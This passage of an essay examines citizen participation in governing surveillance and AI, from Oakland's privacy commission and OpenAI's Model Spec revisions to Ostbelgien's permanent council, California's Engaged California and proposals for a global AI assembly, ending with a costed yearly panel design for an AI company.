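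Oakland's commissioners were volunteers with no lawyer and no staff except a city privacy officer who had other duties. Seattle's privacy office had 18 employees, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance ordinance. Joe DeVries, Oakland's privacy officer, blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" rather than deliberate obstruction by departments. But the effect on the commission's advice was similar either way. Reem Suleiman, a commissioner, questioned whether the commission served any purpose if the facts it relied on were wrong or missing, The Oaklandside reports.

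The council later went against the commission's advice on police cameras. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan for more Flock Safety cameras, citing privacy, and a council committee then split 2–2, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reports that Hofer, by then the commission's former chair, sued the city again that week. In December the full council approved the plan, with seven members in favour and one, Carroll Fife, against, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). The council also added limits on sharing data with federal agencies and police from other states, according to Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras*.

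By the definition above, this was a rejection, not legitimacy-washing. The council could have refused the plan, the commission's opposition was public, and the council did not need to pretend that the commission had agreed. The limits on data sharing addressed some privacy concerns, but nobody can tell how much they were due to the commission and how much to the residents who filled the meetings.

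Even after the vote, the city still had not signed the contract as of August 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). Existing cameras kept running, but the police could not install the new ones. Local observers did not know why the city had not signed, so opponents of the cameras cannot count the delay as a success for public participation.

### Do officials leave out demands to stop?

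Pandey and Saxena think that these cases share a cause, which they call the legibility trap. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agency can show that it listened only by pointing to records, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports.
2. Officials choose the categories for these records before they hear from anyone.
3. The demands that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to use a system, fit none of the categories, so they drop out.

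For example, the city might sort residents' comments about the chatbot under accuracy, privacy, tone and accessibility. A comment such as "hire more caseworkers instead" doesn't clearly fit any of these, so a busy official may file it under "other" or record it as a concern about accuracy. The city could then publish an honest count of every category without revealing that 40 people had opposed the chatbot. This could happen without anyone suppressing anything, which is why Pandey and Saxena think sincere officials and better-run workshops cannot solve the problem.

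This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. Pandey and Saxena picked three cases because they differed in useful ways, so the cases can show how input gets lost but not how often. Both researchers coded every document and discussed their disagreements, but they did not report how often they had agreed. They recommend that future studies report this. Their coding also depends on judgment, especially about what a document should have included.

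Two of the cases also lack documents that the argument needs. The account of Petty's testimony comes from WDET, a public radio station, not from the council's minutes, so it cannot show what officials left out of the record. In Allegheny County, none of the eight documents comes from a community group, although the method called for one in each case. The evidence that families objected comes from an outside study. One of its authors had also written the report on how the tool was developed, so the objection reached at least one person close to the project, though perhaps not before the launch.

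Oakland is the strongest counter-evidence. The commission's recommendation to suspend the licence-plate readers and its vote against the Flock plan were both official acts. In San Diego, the Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) record that in November 2025 the board approved a report on police licence-plate readers that asked the council to "cease the use of" a surveillance tool. A year later, McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* that the council had dropped its surveillance cameras. The board's advice may not have caused that decision, but officials had not lost the demand to stop.

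Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland only partly escaped the trap, because the conflict moved from whether officials would acknowledge opposition to whether they would obey the law. They credit the partial escape to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any consultation, a body outside the agency, a burden on the agency to justify itself, and yearly reports. These conditions are sensible, but the power to refuse belongs to the elected council, and the commission can only advise. The theory may also fit every outcome, if ignored demands confirm it and recorded ones count as a partial escape.

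The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that officials are likely to record a demand to stop if a public body votes on whether to go ahead, and likely to lose it if they collect only comments on how to proceed. The city could test this by comparing a recording of its public meeting with the official summary. Suppose residents made 200 comments, 40 of which opposed the chatbot altogether. If the summary included 64 of the other 160 comments but only two of those 40, it would have included 40% of the suggestions for improvement and 5% of the demands to stop. Researchers could repeat the comparison for a random sample of consultations to find out how common the problem is. The city can also reduce the problem by adding a "do not do this" category before the meeting.

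### Does consulting people make decisions look more legitimate?

In Arvai's experiment with the nuclear generator, people who read that the public had been involved were more supportive of the decision. Later experiments tested how people react when they learn that a government ignored the public's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, ran an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision made by elected representatives, while others read about one that involved a mini-public. When the government adopted all of the mini-public's recommendations, political support tended to be higher than when there was no mini-public. When it adopted none, support was lower. A government that consults people and ignores their advice may therefore have less support than if it hadn't consulted them.

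People also care whether they like the result. Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, concluded from a large number of experiments that a favourable outcome did far more than a fair procedure to make people accept a decision. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, are more optimistic. They found that even people on the losing side thought a process was fairer if citizens had taken part. These findings are compatible, because a resident who opposes the chatbot may think the panel treated her side fairly and still want the city to scrap it.

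Such experiments are limited as a guide to real politics because researchers tell everyone in the study what the mini-public recommended and what the government did with it, whereas most residents will hear only the mayor's announcement. A sponsor might gain support by publicising the consultation and keeping quiet about the recommendations it rejected. The penalty found in Belgium applies only if people learn about the rejections, which is another reason to publish every one.

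An increase in perceived legitimacy is also poor evidence that a process was legitimate, because successful legitimacy-washing would produce the same increase. If an AI company reports that users trust its rules more after hearing about a public consultation, it has measured the effect of the announcement, not whether the people it consulted influenced the rules.

### Is a little influence better than none?

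Many people who run these processes know that they fall short. One industry researcher, who reported often using "participatory" to mean two hours, told Delgado and colleagues that "it's better than nothing". Another said the work would be "rough" and "messy" but was worth doing. The 2023 exercise with Anthropic illustrates their point. Peter and Devlin cite its single adopted principle to show the limits of consultation, but the company might not have added that principle otherwise.

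Harsh criticism may also discourage companies from consulting the public openly. Anthropic published its participants' votes and both constitutions, so critics could work out how little of the public's text it had adopted. A company that consults nobody has no such data for critics to use. If critics call every limited exercise a sham, a company's lawyers may advise it to stop consulting or to stop releasing data. We can't easily tell how often this happens, because a consultation that a sponsor quietly abandons leaves no public trace.

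Delgado and colleagues accept that projects need limited, realistic goals, but they deny that some participation is always better than none. Participation can exploit people, strengthen those who already have power, or replace a more serious process. It also takes people's time. If 60 residents spend four seven-hour days on the chatbot, they give the city 1,680 hours, and some of them might have achieved more by campaigning for extra caseworkers. After years of organising in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to speak and then not answering them is itself a harm, because it wears down their ability to keep taking part in politics.

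Critics can avoid deterring honest sponsors by judging them on what they claim. A company that consults 1,000 people and changes one rule deserves some credit for the change and for reporting it honestly, but it deserves criticism if it says that the public shaped its model. Anthropic was honest in crediting the public for one principle. OpenAI's statement that people largely agreed with its Model Spec is more doubtful, because the participants had never seen the document. Either company would be legitimacy-washing if it told a legislature that its consultation made regulation unnecessary, since participants had no way to decide that question.

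### Signs that outsiders can check

None of the following signs is proof on its own, because each can have an innocent explanation.

The easiest thing to check is whether the sponsor decided before the consultation began. Contracts, budgets, job advertisements and launch plans often carry dates, which an outsider should compare with the date recruitment started, not the date the panel reported. If a city signed a chatbot contract in March and invited residents in May, the city should have to show that it could still have withdrawn. A clause that let it cancel cheaply would be good evidence of this, while a penalty of half the contract's value would suggest that the decision was already final.

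A sponsor that reports no rejected recommendations has probably left something out. Suppose residents make 40 recommendations and the city has a 90% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all 40 is only about 1.5% (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). Real recommendations are not independent, and a cautious panel may propose only what the city already wants. Still, if the city's report lists only successes, a journalist should ask for the panel's original list.

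Participants may also have had no power to refuse the system, which an outsider can check in the mandate. That power means little if participants can't get the documents they need to judge the system, as happened in Oakland. An outsider can also check the sponsor's record. If a city has held ten consultations on surveillance technology and bought it every time, even when most participants objected, there is little reason to expect comments to change the next decision.

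Finally, a sponsor might quote only the participants who praise it. Some of the 60 residents will almost certainly have had complaints, and a video of six of them describing a wonderful weekend is no evidence that the city listened. The convener should survey all the participants anonymously after the city has replied to their recommendations, and publish all the answers. It should also let participants issue their own statement without the city's approval. Journalists can phone a few participants and ask which recommendations the city turned down.

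## Keeping the public involved as the rules change

A year after the panel met, the city's contractor moved the chatbot to a new model and rewrote its instructions. If the new instructions left out the caseworker rule, the mayor's claim that residents chose the chatbot's rules would become less true, even though no one had lied. AI companies run into this problem more often than cities do, because they revise their models and written rules several times a year.

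### How often OpenAI changes the Model Spec

The table lists the revisions OpenAI has announced. The dates from September 2025 to August 2026 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Main changes | Public input |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version | OpenAI invited comments after publishing it |
| 12 February 2025 | Longer text, free for anyone to reuse | Pilot studies with about 1,000 people |
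| 12 September 2025 | New levels of authority, principles for agents | Several wording changes from the collective alignment survey |
| 27 October 2025 | Users with delusions or mania, emotional reliance on the model | None credited |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | None credited |
| 18 August 2026 | Relationships with teenagers, false premises, the model's own limits | None credited |
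| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values | None known |

OpenAI has revised the text four times since it last credited a public exercise, with gaps of about six weeks to eight months between revisions. People outside the company may still have influenced these revisions, since OpenAI accepts comments continuously and consults specialists. But the October 2025 revision added a section on emotional reliance at the top "root" level, and the notes don't mention any public exercise on it.

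OpenAI has also changed how it asks for public input. According to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*, an Investing.com article, people in the early pilot studies reviewed proposed rules as well as the model's behaviour, while participants in the larger 2025 survey saw only answers. OpenAI also said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, which makes it easier to miss when it removes a change the public asked for.

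A model's behaviour can change even when the rules stay the same. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, whose answers people had ranked in the 2025 survey, from ChatGPT in February 2026. Between January and May 2026, the company announced five updates to the tone or style of its fast "Instant" models. A test from the previous autumn would be little help in judging any of these updates.

A citizens' assembly can't keep up with rules as they change. The French climate convention took about nine months, and California's AI exercise took more than five months from launch to report.

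The questions behind the rules last longer than their wording. OpenAI added its principles for teenagers in December 2025 and was still clarifying how close a model should get to teenagers the following August. A panel could have started in January, spent the spring on that question, and reported before the August revision. The need to move quickly is a good reason not to ask the public about every sentence, but it doesn't explain leaving the public out of a question that stayed open for eight months.

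### Ostbelgien's permanent council

The best-known attempt to keep citizens involved permanently is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. The region has about 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which voted in February 2019 to set up two linked bodies.

The citizens' council has 24 members who serve for 18 months. About a third of them leave every six months, so newcomers always work with people who remember the previous round. Members of parliament, the government or any 100 residents can propose topics, and the council chooses which ones go forward. It also follows up on what politicians do with the results, but it makes no recommendations of its own.

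For each topic, the council calls a citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lottery from residents aged 16 or over. The assembly meets over several weekends, writes its recommendations and dissolves. The council then draws its new members from people who have served on an assembly.

Parliament keeps all final decisions but has to respond in public. Assembly members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister. At a later meeting, the politicians say which recommendations they will carry out and give reasons for rejecting the others. Another meeting about a year later reviews what has happened since.

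The first assembly, on nursing care, opened in March 2020, stopped almost immediately because of Covid-19 and finished that autumn. Later assemblies dealt with inclusive schooling and housing. The cycle has continued through a pandemic and an election, whereas Porto Alegre's assemblies and vTaiwan did not survive the loss of their political patrons. Its effect on policy is harder to judge, because the public replies show which recommendations were adopted more clearly than whether the assemblies influenced those decisions.

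An AI company could copy the division of labour, with one group choosing topics and others studying them, so that choosing topics doesn't require expertise in each one and studying a topic doesn't take years of evenings. The scale is harder to copy. An assembly of 50 is one in every 1,600 residents of Ostbelgien, so many people there will know someone who has served. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, and the same share of them would be over 600,000 people. Users also can't vote out a company's management the way Ostbelgien's residents can vote out their parliament.

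### California asks about AI

California has come closest to a standing public process on AI. In February 2025 the state launched Engaged California, an online platform, which it used first for recovery from the Los Angeles fires and then to gather ideas from state employees. On 7 May 2026 it opened the platform to every resident and asked them about AI's effects on work and the economy and what the state should do about them (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

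The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and small groups then discussed the answers online, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged California counts 2,706 participants, about one in 14,000 of the state's roughly 39 million people. They signed themselves up, though that number would have been plenty for a survey if the state had picked them at random. The state chose people for the discussions by lottery, but only from participants who had asked to join, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

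The governor's office announced the report on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. The state had asked about work and the economy, but none of these themes is mainly about jobs. Participants may have pushed the discussion beyond the question, which would be a good sign, or whoever sorted the comments may have chosen broad headings. Checking the original comments would show which explanation is right.

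The state made a modest promise. An executive order of 21 May directed departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation. In October the governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a list of AI laws. One of those laws, SB 53, dates from September 2025, eight months before the exercise opened, so participants can't have influenced it. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, less than three months after the report came out, and his successor has made no promise to the participants.

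A new law deals with part of that problem by making Engaged California a permanent programme from 1 January 2027 (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). The table compares it with Ostbelgien.

| | Ostbelgien | California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic | A council of citizens | The leader of either legislative chamber, or the governor's Secretary of Government Operations |
| Who takes part | A lottery among residents | A "diverse group" that the state recruits |
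| What politicians owe | A public reply with reasons | No reply, but officials must report each year on what happened |
| When it runs | On a regular cycle | When someone picks a topic and there is money for it, or in an emergency |

The law's best feature is its yearly report, in which officials must list every recommendation, say whether it needs a new law or more money, and report in later years whether anyone carried it out and whether it helped. Few of the sponsors described in earlier sections have committed to anything similar. The law also bars outside organisations that pay for an exercise from choosing its topic or taking part.

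Its weakness is that the legislature's leaders and the governor's office control the agenda. If they would rather not hear from the public about a surveillance contract, nobody else can put it on the platform. Funding is uncertain too. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026) says the office that runs the programme could absorb the cost of the new requirements, but that other agencies might together spend more than $150,000 a year helping with the programme. The bill provided no money for this.

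### Six universities and a campaign at the UN

Smaller institutions can give people more direct influence. In 2024 six European universities began a project in which students would help write rules on using AI in academic work. The American University in Bulgaria led the project and announced a grant of $100,000. *Deliberating AI*, a conference notice from the AMICAL consortium of universities, reports that each of the six held a series of student-led workshops, and that the organisers had to deal with power dynamics and conflicting interests on campus.

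At BISLA, a liberal arts college in Bratislava, students, staff and faculty spent December to March learning about AI before they worked on a common policy, according to BISLA's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This order was sensible, and the participants were the people who would have to follow the rules. AMICAL says the workshops led to "policy discussions and agreements". An outsider would need each university's old and new rules to see how much the students changed them.

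AUBG's *The AI Aware Universities Final Gathering Brought Together Students from Six Institutions* records that the project has ended. Most students who took part will graduate within four years, and the tools they discussed will change much sooner. A university could keep the process going with little effort by giving each new intake an hour to propose changes and having a student-staff committee respond to the proposals every spring.

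The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It is targeting the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups met in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign launched a white paper around that meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for how the next dialogue could include citizens.

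By September the campaign was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for local assemblies. It has supporters and a plan, but it doesn't yet have any turnout to measure or recommendations for governments to answer. The dialogue can't make rules that bind states, even if the campaign wins an official place in it. The most the campaign could gain soon is a guaranteed slot on the agenda and a written reply from the chairs. It would be worth securing both before asking thousands of people to spend their weekends on assemblies.

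### Should a global assembly set the pace of AI?

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, set out a plan in August 2026 for reaching most of humanity. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. Online groups with AI facilitators would then debate and correct the draft in real time. National and local assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly could approve, amend or replace the result.

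Landemore acknowledges several problems with the plan. The users of a few chatbots don't represent humanity, the models that summarise their answers have values of their own, and nobody can easily check how a model turned a million comments into a paragraph. She answers that many early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections took generations, however, and she argues for starting with chatbots because there may be only a few years.

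Landemore is probably right that collecting opinions is no longer the obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, complains that the programme never grew to match the company's reach. She overstates the results of Anthropic's 2023 experiment when she says it proved that the first stage can work.

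The following month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, she and Audrey Tang proposed an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments (Landemore and Tang, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that AI development should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that neither the companies nor the US and Chinese governments can act on this alone, because each fears that a rival will keep going.

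They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice if

p × 10 > 4,

where p is the chance that every rival slows down too. The company needs to be more than 40% sure. With five rivals, each 80% likely to hold back, p is only 33% (0.8^5) and the company races. If better monitoring raises each figure to 90%, p becomes 59% and the company slows down. Nobody has forced it to, and its goals haven't changed.

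Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness whom all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on the evaluators.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 4, a company or government does better by racing no matter what the others do, and knowing that its rivals have slowed down makes racing more tempting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance that rivals will slow down doesn't solve it. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Some officials clearly disagree, and an assembly would have to change their minds before such assurance could work.

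It is also unclear why they would trust an assembly's reports. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on technical evaluators. Beijing would also have to let people in China speak freely, and Washington would have to believe that those people had done so. An assembly could more realistically choose the thresholds and approve the evaluators, so that the companies no longer do both.

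*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a workable way to keep the public involved. An assembly could set limits before an emergency, let officials act quickly within them, and judge afterwards whether those officials had acted legitimately. It wouldn't have to meet every time a company released a model.

Nobody could force anyone to follow the global constitution Landemore proposes. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it, and she concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily. She hopes that states and companies that refuse to follow the constitution will lose access to joint research and favourable deals on computer chips. But other states and companies would have to withhold these benefits, and the assembly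 is meant to restrain them too.

Funding creates a similar dependence. In August Landemore asked AI companies to pay for the process and provide the platform. In September she and Tang wanted an assembly independent of the companies, which would need another source of money or strong protection from its donors. California's rule that donors can't choose the topic is a good start. Companies could also pay several years' costs into a trust in advance, so they couldn't cut the budget if they disliked the assembly's answer.

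Tang, with Roy and Lessig, earlier objected to putting AI between the members of an assembly. That objection also raises a difficulty for the first stage of Landemore's August plan, in which people talk to an AI model alone. Landemore treats this stage as a quick draft for people to correct later, but if the later stages never get funding, the uncorrected draft will be the only result.

An assembly can also fail because nobody remains to defend its work after it ends. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. If a company quietly drops a rule after a panel has disbanded, a union or neighbourhood group is still there to object. Inviting people back repeatedly doesn't solve this if it wears out the same few volunteers.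 Rotating members spreads the work, and lasting organisations can watch for broken promises between panels.

### Democracy Levels

A company can give the public more power without waiting for a global assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, proposes a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. It runs from Level 0, where the organisation decides alone, to Level 5, where it has handed a whole area of decisions to a democratic system. In between, the public first informs decisions, then makes them, and eventually chooses which questions to take up. The framework also covers the quality of the process, which Arnstein's ladder leaves out.

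The scale suits AI companies because they can apply it to one area at a time. A company could let a panel decide how its model treats political topics while keeping control of its rules on biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 survey would rank near the bottom, since participants could inform the company's decisions but not make them.

A company could cheat by giving users full control over something minor, such as the model's greeting, and advertising a high level of participation. The level therefore means little without a list of the decisions the company has kept for itself. It also needs a date, because a company can lower it later, as Facebook did when it abolished its formally binding user votes.

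### A yearly process for one AI company

A modest design could borrow Ostbelgien's two bodies and California's yearly report. The company would hire an independent convener on a three-year contract and pay the contract money into a trust at the start. A council of 24 former panel members would choose the questions. In the first year, when there are no former members yet, the convener could choose the council by lottery.

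| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The council picks two questions from complaints, petitions and the company's own suggestions |
| February–March | The convener recruits 100 people by lottery and checks the briefing with critics of the company |
| April–May | The panel meets for 32 hours: one weekend in person and six online sessions of three hours |
| Early June | The panel publishes its recommendations, with sample answers that follow or break each one |
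| Early August | The company's 60 days run out: it must have adopted each recommendation or explained why not |
| September | The new rules take effect, and an outside body tests models with and without them |
| December | The company, the convener and the council each publish their own account of the year |

The panel should consider questions about values that will still matter in September, such as how a model should treat a lonely teenager, and leave the exact wording to staff. The sample answers matter more than the wording because testers can reuse them after the company rewrites the document.

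If the company wanted to change one of these rules during the year, it would send the council the old text, the new text and its reason, and the council would have 14 days to publish an opinion. The company could make the change even if the council objected. In an emergency it could change the rule immediately, but the change would expire after 90 days unless the company had asked the council for an opinion by then. Four such reviews a year, at six hours each, would take a council member 24 hours, and choosing questions and following up might take another 16.

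With pay at $30 an hour, a panel from a single country might cost:

| Item | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for 100 panel members, 32 hours each | $96,000 |
| Pay for 24 council members, 40 hours each | $29,000 |
| Travel, hotels and childcare for the weekend | $150,000 |
| Postal invitations and follow-up calls | $45,000 |
| Convener's staff, moderators and experts | $350,000 |
| One full test and two retests | $80,000 |
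| Outside evaluation | $50,000 |
| Total | $800,000 |

Published budgets suggest these estimates are the right order of magnitude. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British parliament commissioned, had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members in 2020, or about £4,800 each. The French climate convention had about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 each. At those rates, 100 members would cost between £480,000 and €3.6 million. A large AI company could easily pay any of these sums. A city would probably have to drop the hotels and run the process every second year.

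Votes by a panel of 100 have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the company should treat a 54 to 46 vote as a split and publish both sides' reasons. A panel from one country also can't represent users elsewhere. The company could move the panel to a different country each year, or run panels in three countries at once for about three times the price and compare their answers.

The retests are the cheapest part and the one a company is most likely to skip. The outside body should repeat its test at least twice a year, and whenever the company changes a rule that came from the panel or replaces its main model. Suppose a model follows the panel's rule on teenagers in 92% of 200 test conversations in September, and its successor follows it in 84% of another 200 in January. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points in samples of this size, so the new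 model probably does follow the rule less often. The company should then have 30 days to repair the model or tell the council that it no longer intends to follow the rule.
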